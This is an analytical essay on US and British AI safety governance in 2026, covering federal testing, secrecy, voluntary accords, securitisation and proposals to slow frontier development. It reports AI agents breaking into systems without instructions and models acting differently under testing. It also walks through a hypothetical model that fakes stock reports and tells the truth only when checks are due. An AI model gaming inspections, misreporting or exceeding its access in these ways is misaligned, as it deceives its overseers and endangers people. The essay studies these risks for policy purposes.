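Some people think the move could help CAISI, because officials close to the president are more likely to get attention and money. An episode in mid-2026 supports their view. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people including David Sacks, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Trump's chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's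 findings apparently made little difference, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

Moving testers into the White House may get officials to listen to them, but it doesn't protect them if they deliver bad news. A director who expects to be dismissed for an inconvenient report has a reason to write a mild one, and the next director will know what happened to Burns. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. But the government still fails this test, because testers aren't independent if they depend on the goodwill of people they may have to contradict.

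### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created the main federal procedure for reviewing frontier models. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the NSA first runs classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then consults three other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These organisations get the model before other customers so that they can use it to strengthen their defences.

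Companies can decline to take part at any stage. In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This procedure can require little, even for the faulty model from the earlier example, which sometimes works around its operators' limits. Its developer could decide not to submit it. If the developer did submit it, the NSA would measure its hacking ability. A model can ignore its limits without being an expert hacker, so this one might never become a covered model. Even if it did, the order would give officials no power to insist on the two-month repair. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the company has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place.

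The review would also have come too late to prevent the failures of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the review takes place only shortly before release. Under another part of the order, the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This covers misuse, but it would be hard to apply to an agent that acts without instructions, because the main computer crime law punishes people who gain access intentionally.

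Trump was due to sign an earlier, stronger draft on 21 May, but called it off because, according to CBS News, he didn't want the government to slow innovation. He had already removed the one general duty that Biden had imposed on frontier developers. Biden's 2023 order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold above every model then in use, to tell the government about the training run and the results of their safety tests. It would not have let officials stop a release either.

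Voluntary review still has some value. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process was "productive". Ropes & Gray expects that companies that stay out could face informal pressure to join, and that others may come to judge them by the voluntary rules.

The government also has more power than the order suggests. It took Mythos and Fable offline through export controls, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. These were serious interventions against the leading American companies, and they show that officials would give up some speed when a model worried them. But nobody outside the government knew what standard the models had to meet. In August a group of senators asked for clear standards in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They argued that these would "strengthen, not weaken, national security" because companies that knew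 the rules would keep building trusted models.

The federal government can therefore stop a dangerous model if enough powerful people object to it, but no general rule requires companies to test models or fix faults. This is weak enforcement, though Britain's institute has no direct power over companies either.

### What the government keeps secret

The White House finished the testing framework required by the June order on time, at the end of July, but did not publish it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had confirmed the tests are voluntary and concern hacking. In early August, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which had not seen the details before. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without an invitation might have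 to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. Developers of open-source models were largely in that position, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition from both left and right called for the framework to be published.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October, the government refused to release it, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* called an agreement struck in September. It withheld all 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, arguing that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

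The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another, also seven pages, is a draft of the June order dated three days after Trump cancelled the May signing, and it is the only record the government offered on the scheme's legal basis. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules.

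Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the test questions became public, developers could train their models to pass them, and a detailed account of what a model can break into would help criminals. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review's real use is to give the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column compares AI testing with aviation in the 1920s and argues that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

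These arguments justify hiding the questions and some of the answers, but not the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects to hiding those, warning that secrecy lets people suspect favouritism whenever the government approves one company's model and blocks another's. This worry is reasonable after the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. If the columnist is right that the tests can't yet show much, the public has even more reason to know that before relying on them.

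CAISI's own findings have also become harder to obtain. In late 2024, under its old name, it published the results of tests it ran with Britain on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing its assessments, citing national security. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for the decision to be relaxed in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). He agreed that some matters belonged with the NSA, but argued that published tests help American researchers and show businesses where Chinese models are unsafe.

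Some publication continued during the halt. In July CAISI and AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and in October NIST helped to publish the guidance on control incidents. Neither contains findings about an American model. The administration has even stopped some publications that its own policy called for. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations.

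The US government tells the public something about how dangerous Chinese models are, but very little about the American models that most Americans use. This would be less serious if an independent body had access to the secret results, but CAISI is not such a body, and Congress has had to ask for basic information by letter.

### The Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 leaves most supervision to the companies. Duball calls it a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nothing in it is legally binding. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this approach at the signing, preferring to work with companies instead of regulating them.

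*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, published by iDNES.cz, describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, a team to run them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to oversee the people doing the checking. On 3 December, officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA published from a White House statement.

| Layer | What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|---|
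| Internal controls | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee | "Aim to" have a committee of its board meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

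The commitment on alignment is the most important of these. Its controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", the kind of access that occurred at Hugging Face and on the Medicare portal. Unlike the June procedure, the controls can apply to models a company has not yet released. They also address how a model behaves, not only what it can do. If companies implement them well, the controls could prevent more harm than a review before release.

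The companies choose and pay for every layer, though. Listed companies similarly hire their own financial auditors, and their boards have audit committees. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned large consulting fees from it, had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and making executives legally responsible for their companies' accounts. The Accord has auditors and committees, but it has no public inspectors and doesn't make executives legally responsible. AI auditors also have no equivalent of accounting rules, so two of them could check the same model for different things and both report that it had passed.

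The Associated Press found in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The dates agreed in December make monitoring easier, because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor. It is harder to find out whether the auditor had enough access, and AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The list of signatories is also incomplete. Microsoft did not sign the Accord, although it agreed to let CAISI test its models. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, did sign.

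If a company publicly promises controls and never introduces them, the Federal Trade Commission might bring a case against it for deceiving customers. This gives some protection against empty promises, but it does not stop companies from promising only weak controls.

### Federal action against state laws

In the US, only states have passed laws written specifically for the dangers of frontier models, notably California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In his order of 11 December 2025, Trump created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had such laws.

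The only law he named was Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers. But he also told the department to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, and disclosure is the main requirement of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but not for frontier safety.

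A single national standard would be a reasonable aim, because a company shouldn't have to write fifty different safety reports about the same model, and a federal agency can see classified evidence that a state can't. But this argument assumes that the federal government has a standard to replace the state laws. It had none when Trump signed the December order, and the June order created no binding duties. If he had succeeded in overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act, no American law would have required a frontier developer to publish a safety policy.

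He has not succeeded so far. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill included a clause overriding state laws, but most Democrats thought the clause too broad, which left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

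The attempt to remove the only binding rules is the best evidence for the stronger charge that the policy makes AI more dangerous. It goes beyond neglect, such as failing to fund a testing centre, because removing the rules would reduce protection. The attempt has mostly failed, so the damage is limited to any rules that other states decided not to pass for fear of a lawsuit. Nobody has measured that effect.

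### How the government responded to failures

The government recognised some of the dangers before the incidents of 2026. The Action Plan of July 2025 proposed research on interpretability, control and robustness in three forms: the DARPA programme, priority for these subjects in the federal research plan, and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. These subjects are central to AI safety, and Biden's supporters would have welcomed all three proposals. But the plan set no budget or deadline for any of them. In 2026 CNAS was still urging DARPA to fund basic alignment research, which suggests the programme had not met the need.

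In July 2026, OpenAI said that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The first federal measure came ten days later, when the White House finished the testing framework it had already been working on. The framework measures whether a model can hack. It was already known that OpenAI's models could, and the new problem was that they had done so without instructions.

Later measures addressed this problem more directly. Guidance on control incidents appeared on 16 October, exactly three months after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. It gave organisations a common definition and advice on how to respond. Congress had separately told the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act, to develop its own standards for assessing models. The December agreement on monitoring alignment came seven weeks after the guidance. This is fairly quick for a government, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that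 officials don't care about loss of control.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force is harder to judge. He said in October that its task is to coordinate the federal effort so that America continues to lead the world in super intelligence. It has also begun a 120-day review, which will last until at least February 2027. Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. The council's members include Sacks, who has pressed Trump not to regulate AI. The report could still be useful, but his membership is a reason to check whether it seriously considers compulsory measures.

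The government has responded to the summer's incidents, and its later responses have been better targeted than the first. All of them rely on companies to supervise themselves, including the companies whose supervision failed. People who expected binding rules will think this inadequate, but those who think officials don't yet know which rules would work may consider guidance and audits a sensible first step, provided that the government takes further action if they fail.

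### How far dominance explains the gaps

The dominance policy explains the lack of compulsory safety rules better than it explains the other gaps. Trump gave speed as his reason for cancelling the May signing, and he justified the December 2025 order by saying that state laws would make it harder for American companies to win. In both cases, his stated reasons connect the aim of dominance to a weaker safety measure. But that aim does not fully explain the lack of compulsory rules, because Biden never adopted it and did not require licences either, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law under either president.

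The other gaps have different causes. CAISI's budget was already small before the policy. Burns lost his job at least partly because of a feud with his former employer, and the same hostility affected the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Officials defended the secrecy by citing the danger of helping hackers and foreign governments, not the harm of delay. Rivalry among departments made matters worse. Lutnick's department, the treasury secretary and the White House staff all wanted to decide what happened to Mythos, and CAISI, with $10 million and no legal authority, was unlikely to prevail.

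Some gaps exist because the science is immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely they act, even for a job as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes made along the way. More money would speed up this work, but no reliable test of alignment was available to any government in 2025.

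A government determined to dominate AI would have good reasons to strengthen CAISI. Budd wants CAISI's findings published because they reveal the weaknesses of Chinese models, and OpenAI, which has as much to gain from a fast release as anyone, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Blocking Mythos and Fable also slowed the United States somewhat, at least for a time. The government seems to treat safety as important when an alarming model appears and otherwise to leave it to whoever has the president's attention, rather than to have weighed safety against speed and consistently chosen speed.

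The administration could appoint a director, protect him from dismissal over his findings, double CAISI's budget and publish the framework's general criteria without delaying any model. That weakens the claim that pursuing dominance must lead to neglect of safety, but it strengthens the charge that the administration has neglected it. Supporters of dominance can cite the race with China to defend refusing long delays, but not to defend leaving the director's post empty or keeping seven pages of rules secret.

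## What is lost when safety is argued for as national security

People who want the American government to do more about AI safety often present it as a matter of national security, because the Trump administration is more likely to listen to that argument. Political scientists call this securitisation. Once officials accept that something threatens the nation, they can spend more on it, act faster and explain themselves less than in ordinary politics. But they also gain more say over which dangers count and how much risk is acceptable, so "safety" may come to mean something other than what the advocates intended.

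*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the most detailed case that this has already happened. Khlaaf and West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have both used a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to replace a demanding idea of safety with a vague one, and that this will weaken American defence.

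### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Engineers consider a system safe if it is unlikely enough to harm people, the environment or important property, and somebody has to decide how unlikely is enough. Khlaaf and West take their account of how to decide this from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk.

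For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he thought comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life, and he wanted designers to aim far lower. In a district of 50,000 people, the limit would be five deaths a year. If engineers calculated that a planned reactor would cause 20, its owner would have to change the design before switching the reactor on, however badly the country needed the electricity.

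Engineers use such a threshold to work out how reliable each part of the system must be. Suppose a reactor would overheat dangerously once a year without its automatic shutdown, and the threshold allows this once in 5,000 years. The shutdown may then fail only once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02% of the time. On the four-level scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, this is level 3, which covers failure rates from 0.01% to 0.1%. Level 1, the least demanding, allows 1% to 10%.

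Proving a failure rate of 0.02% by testing alone would take about 15,000 tests without a failure. Engineers therefore also study how each part could fail and what would happen next. They present the results in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate a risk, and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. One of his examples shows why a calculation can't settle that decision. Many people would consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the total number of days is the same. He associated simply adding up the harm with autocracies.

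### Safety revisionism

Khlaaf and West use "safety revisionism" to mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but replacing its methods with looser ones. They focus on three terms.

| Term | In engineering | In AI, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from causing unacceptable harm in a particular use | Making a model follow human intentions, or keeping dangerous abilities from spreading |
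| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a threshold chosen beforehand | Partly a way for developers to choose their own target |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds | Prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful answers |

The most persuasive criticism concerns safety cases. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind treated a safety case as a basis for setting a target, so the company would choose the standard it had to meet. AI laboratories have also proposed to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they have not defined a catastrophe or said how unlikely it must be.

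Khlaaf and West also object to testing models without a specific use in mind. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. An army can learn little about whether a model can choose targets from its score on a set of puzzles. Even if a model refuses 100 dangerous requests out of 100, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, which would put it at level 1. That estimate also applies only to requests like those in the test.

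Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they treat alignment as a corrupted version of safety. Some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, which a reactor's shutdown system does not do, so alignment researchers have a problem that Starr did not have. In 2025, Khlaaf and West also described harm from models acting autonomously as speculative. That became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

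Their account of motives is also too broad. Some people who warn about superintelligence want the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but the Future of Life Institute, which shares the worry, has campaigned for a pause and later a ban.

### How looser standards could harm defence

The military calls the people responsible for managing a system's risks "duty holders". Khlaaf and West fear that duty holders will see a document called a safety case and assume the system meets military standards. The duty holders might then approve a system that nobody has shown to be reliable enough for its task.

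Commercial models also give an enemy more ways to attack. Armed forces use models that share data and software with civilian products, so someone who tampers with public training data could affect a weapon or an intelligence system. An enemy might also extract sensitive information that a model learned in training.

Errors accumulate when armies connect several systems. If one model translates an intercepted call, a second identifies the speaker and a third estimates how many civilians are nearby, and each is independently right 90% of the time, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Khlaaf and West cite Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic despite evidence that such models were poor at Arabic. Another algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, but did not account for phones that were switched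 off or children who had none.

Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, similarly warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon had set up to work out how to evaluate such models, tested their general capabilities instead of applying the usual engineering standards. The Pentagon then replaced the task force with a unit for rapid experimentation.

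Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which came after the paper, fits its argument in one respect. He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, which expresses a tolerance for risk, but he gave no threshold at which a commander would have to stop. However, he is a public official who answers to an elected president. Khlaaf and West feared that technologists would make such decisions themselves, but here the government made the decision, against one technology company's advice.

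They show several ways in which lower standards could weaken an army, but don't compare that loss with what the army would lose by adopting AI more slowly. They also admit that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades. Until then, their argument supports keeping AI models out of the most dangerous military uses, but it doesn't settle how a commander should treat a model that sorts maintenance reports.

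### Harms without an enemy

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK Government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". The announcement also ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". According to Fortune (2025), Kyle had "struck a very similar note" to Vance.

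The institute's focus did change, at least on paper. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) pointed out that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from researchers including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. If a welfare office's model wrongly rejects disabled applicants, it may harm thousands of people without involving a criminal, a weapon or a foreign state.

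Kyle (2025) answered this ten days after the announcement, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through work on responsible adoption and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This is a reasonable division of labour, but those programmes don't have the institute's early access to frontier models. He also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images, so it still covered some harms to private citizens.

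In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the prospect of the renamed institute examining military AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear these systems before they were ready.

An institute's name is only weak evidence of what it does. Australia's AI Safety Institute has kept the word "safety", which the UK's AI Security Institute dropped, but DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes an agreement under which the two institutes will do much the same work, tracking what frontier models can do and developing ways to test them.

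Critics also cite the June 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Kraus noticed that it never uses the word "safety". The leaders instead wanted AI that "promotes our national security" (G7, 2025). Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves.

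But in the 2025 statement, prosperity had replaced both safety and security. The statement is mostly about helping small businesses use AI and finding enough electricity for data centres. It promises respect for human rights and privacy, but leaves out biological weapons and most other dangers. Kraus attributes the change to Trump's influence, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success, and notes that France had turned against strict rules before Trump returned to office.

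The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) gives the critics somewhat better evidence. By then the leaders were worried about frontier models again, but they asked for work on finance, jobs and cybersecurity, and the word "safety" appears only in "social safety nets".

### Who is allowed to check

A safety case is worth more when someone independent can examine it. Khlaaf and West point out that with military AI, companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them. The White House's unpublished testing framework adds to this secrecy.

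American secrecy also affected an ally in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report relayed in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the request came from the national cyber director's office, and that an official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Earlier that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access.

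The White House wanted to be sure the models were secure before foreigners received them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The concern is legitimate, since information could leak from each additional tester. But the British institute has published more weaknesses in American models than its American counterpart has. Suppose each institute would find 60% of a model's serious faults, independently of the other. Together they would miss 16% of the faults, but if a company released the model after only the American tests, 40% would be undetected at release.

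Access had returned by 12 October, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The interruption was short, but Britain could not have prevented it and can't rule out another.

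### One country's security and another's

National security is about protecting one country, and measures that do so can expose others. On 12 June 2026, the American government cited national security in ordering the AI models Mythos and Fable offline, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). The order may have kept powerful hacking tools from America's enemies, but any European bank that had been using the models to find its own security weaknesses lost a means of defence.

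Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, raised the problem at the G7 summit a few days later. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), she asked for access to the best models and pointed out that the European and American financial systems are connected. A successful attack on a European bank could therefore cost American banks money too. Bitter reports that the other G7 members are also spending heavily to depend less on American technology, which is the opposite of what a policy of dominance is meant to achieve.

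A conflict can also arise within a security agency. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy. America's NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not yet installed Microsoft's fix.

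AI makes governments choose more often between repairing a software flaw and leaving it open. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An agency concerned only with safety would want every such flaw repaired, but an intelligence agency has a reason to leave a few open.

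Arguing for safety as national security can discourage the US from sharing even alignment research, though a misaligned Chinese system could endanger Americans too. CNAS and others argue that alignment makes military AI more usable. If they are right, an American official has a reason to keep the best alignment methods from China, because they would make Chinese weapons more dependable. Advocates who promote alignment to the Pentagon as a military advantage therefore make it harder to argue for sharing it. Methods for preventing AI agents from escaping accidentally may still be worth sharing, since an escaped agent could harm any country.

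### What the security argument can achieve

Advocates who argue for safety as national security can reply that they have little choice in Washington. Kraus notes that many Republicans distrust the phrase "AI safety". In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called ‘safety’ standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. An official who shares Cruz's view may ignore a paper on safety but read one on national security.

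The order against Mythos and Fable gives this reply some support. But according to Business Standard, officials blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. They were concerned about who could use the models, which is a different question from whether the models would stay within their operators' limits. The guidance on control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA is better evidence, because it covers actions that models take without being instructed to.

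The British institute has continued to receive government money since its name changed from safety to security, but there is no proof that the new name attracted the funding. The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, along with £100 million for a new laboratory to detect and track biological threats. Kraus records that Britain had already announced £100 million for the institute's forerunner in early 2023, when ministers still talked about safety.

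Links with security agencies have more definite benefits. The British institute can work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, and can learn about threats that a university laboratory would never hear of. It gained less in authority, because it still tests models under voluntary agreements.

A government can treat some AI risks as security problems and regulate others in ordinary ways. Turner's *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks* reports that in July 2026 British ministers were reviewing the safety rules for AI toys while the foreign secretary prepared to call AI the decade's biggest security challenge. But ordinary regulation is not guaranteed. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them. Kraus does not include the security argument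 among the reasons for this retreat, so abandoning that argument would probably not have prevented either move.

### A misaligned model that cannot hack

These objections and replies can be tested on one case. Suppose an army's medical service uses a small AI model to manage its blood supplies. In training, the model scored well when its reports showed no shortages, so it learned to report blood that isn't there. The model can't hack into anything or help anyone make a weapon, but it is misaligned, and its false reports could kill soldiers.

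The NSA's tests under the June 2026 order would not catch this model, because they measure hacking ability. If the model passed, a buyer who took "tested by the NSA" to mean safe might even trust it more. In this case the critics are right that a test built around dangerous skills can miss a danger to the armed forces.

The British institute has a broader remit. In his letter, Kyle accepted a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute could therefore look for false reporting within its security remit. But it concentrates on frontier models and would probably never see a small model built for a single task.

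Britain may also address the problem in a security law. In October Narayan promised amendments to a cyber security bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans put no obligation on AI developers and that any reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. Even a strong reporting duty would help only after someone had noticed an incident.

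The method Khlaaf and West defend would do better. An engineer preparing a safety case would ask what happens if the reported stock is wrong and require a check, such as a weekly count of the refrigerators. The engineer would not need to know whether the cause was a misaligned model, a software bug or a tired clerk. The check would cost little and hardly slow the adoption of AI.

But the method depends on knowing the system's task in advance. An engineer can list the hazards of managing blood, but would struggle to do so for a general agent that does research one day and handles payments the next. Measured failure rates are also unreliable if a model behaves differently under inspection. A model that learned when the refrigerators would be counted could report stock accurately in those weeks and invent it in the others. The engineer would then need evidence about alignment to know whether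 the measured rate would hold in use. Khlaaf and West too quickly dismiss such evidence as a distraction from safety.

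## Proposals for pursuing both goals

Most people who want the United States to lead in AI and also make it safe accept only part of the argument for dominance. Some think the country can give up part of its lead to work on safety and still stay ahead. Others doubt that rivals would let it keep a decisive lead, or think an agreement with China would protect it better than staying ahead.

### Slowing down within the limits of a lead

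In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He argued for acting now because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

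He does not want companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need a waiver from the government.
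3. Democratic governments seek agreements with China. Aditya Sinha, a policy analyst, describes four levels in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei accepts most of the argument for dominance. His company, Anthropic, holds that democracies must lead in AI. He insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants their lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He rejects only the last premise, because he thinks the United States gains more security from careful development than it loses by giving up speed, as long as China stays behind.

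In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination. If that danger is smaller than Amodei thinks, the United States could slow down more than he allows.

Amodei would use the extra time for alignment research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how these faults arise. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

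But a year or two is longer than the American lead, which is four to eight months by most measurements. Companies could gain that much time only if the lead grew, Chinese progress slowed along with American progress, or China agreed to slow down too.

### Whether the lead is long enough

Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat if American progress did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American ones. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap.

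These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a limit on computing power would shorten the lead, if every doubling of the ratio between the two countries adds the same amount of time. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each adds about three and a quarter months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would therefore lose about half of a lead of six or seven months. ChinaTalk similarly expects limits on inputs to take away much of the lead, but probably not all of it.

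Holding back finished models for longer would reduce the lead less, but it would not slow research, so it would not give alignment researchers more time before the next model.

Amodei also wants to block chip sales, smuggling and distillation. Slowing down can be compatible with trying to widen the lead, though Sinha sees a tension between them. If better security ended all copying, the American lead might grow to about 13 months. Chinese progress would no longer depend on American progress, so a six-month American halt would shorten the lead by the full six months, to about seven months, which is roughly what it is now.

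Sinha's other objection is harder to answer. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader may pause alone while the follower keeps racing, and a longer lead makes the follower harder to persuade to pause. Chip controls could therefore give the US room to slow down while making a shared slowdown less likely. Sinha thinks Beijing would be more willing to slow down if it expected a catastrophe to do more harm, but Amodei wrote only one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing, compared with three paragraphs about chips.

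### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a federal law that would require risk assessments, audited tests and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a pace for frontier AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

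If a new model makes research *k* times as fast, a company that has to keep using its old model for *W* days loses *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days of progress. With a 90-day wait, it loses 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 72 days if it makes research five times as fast. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is accelerating it most. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

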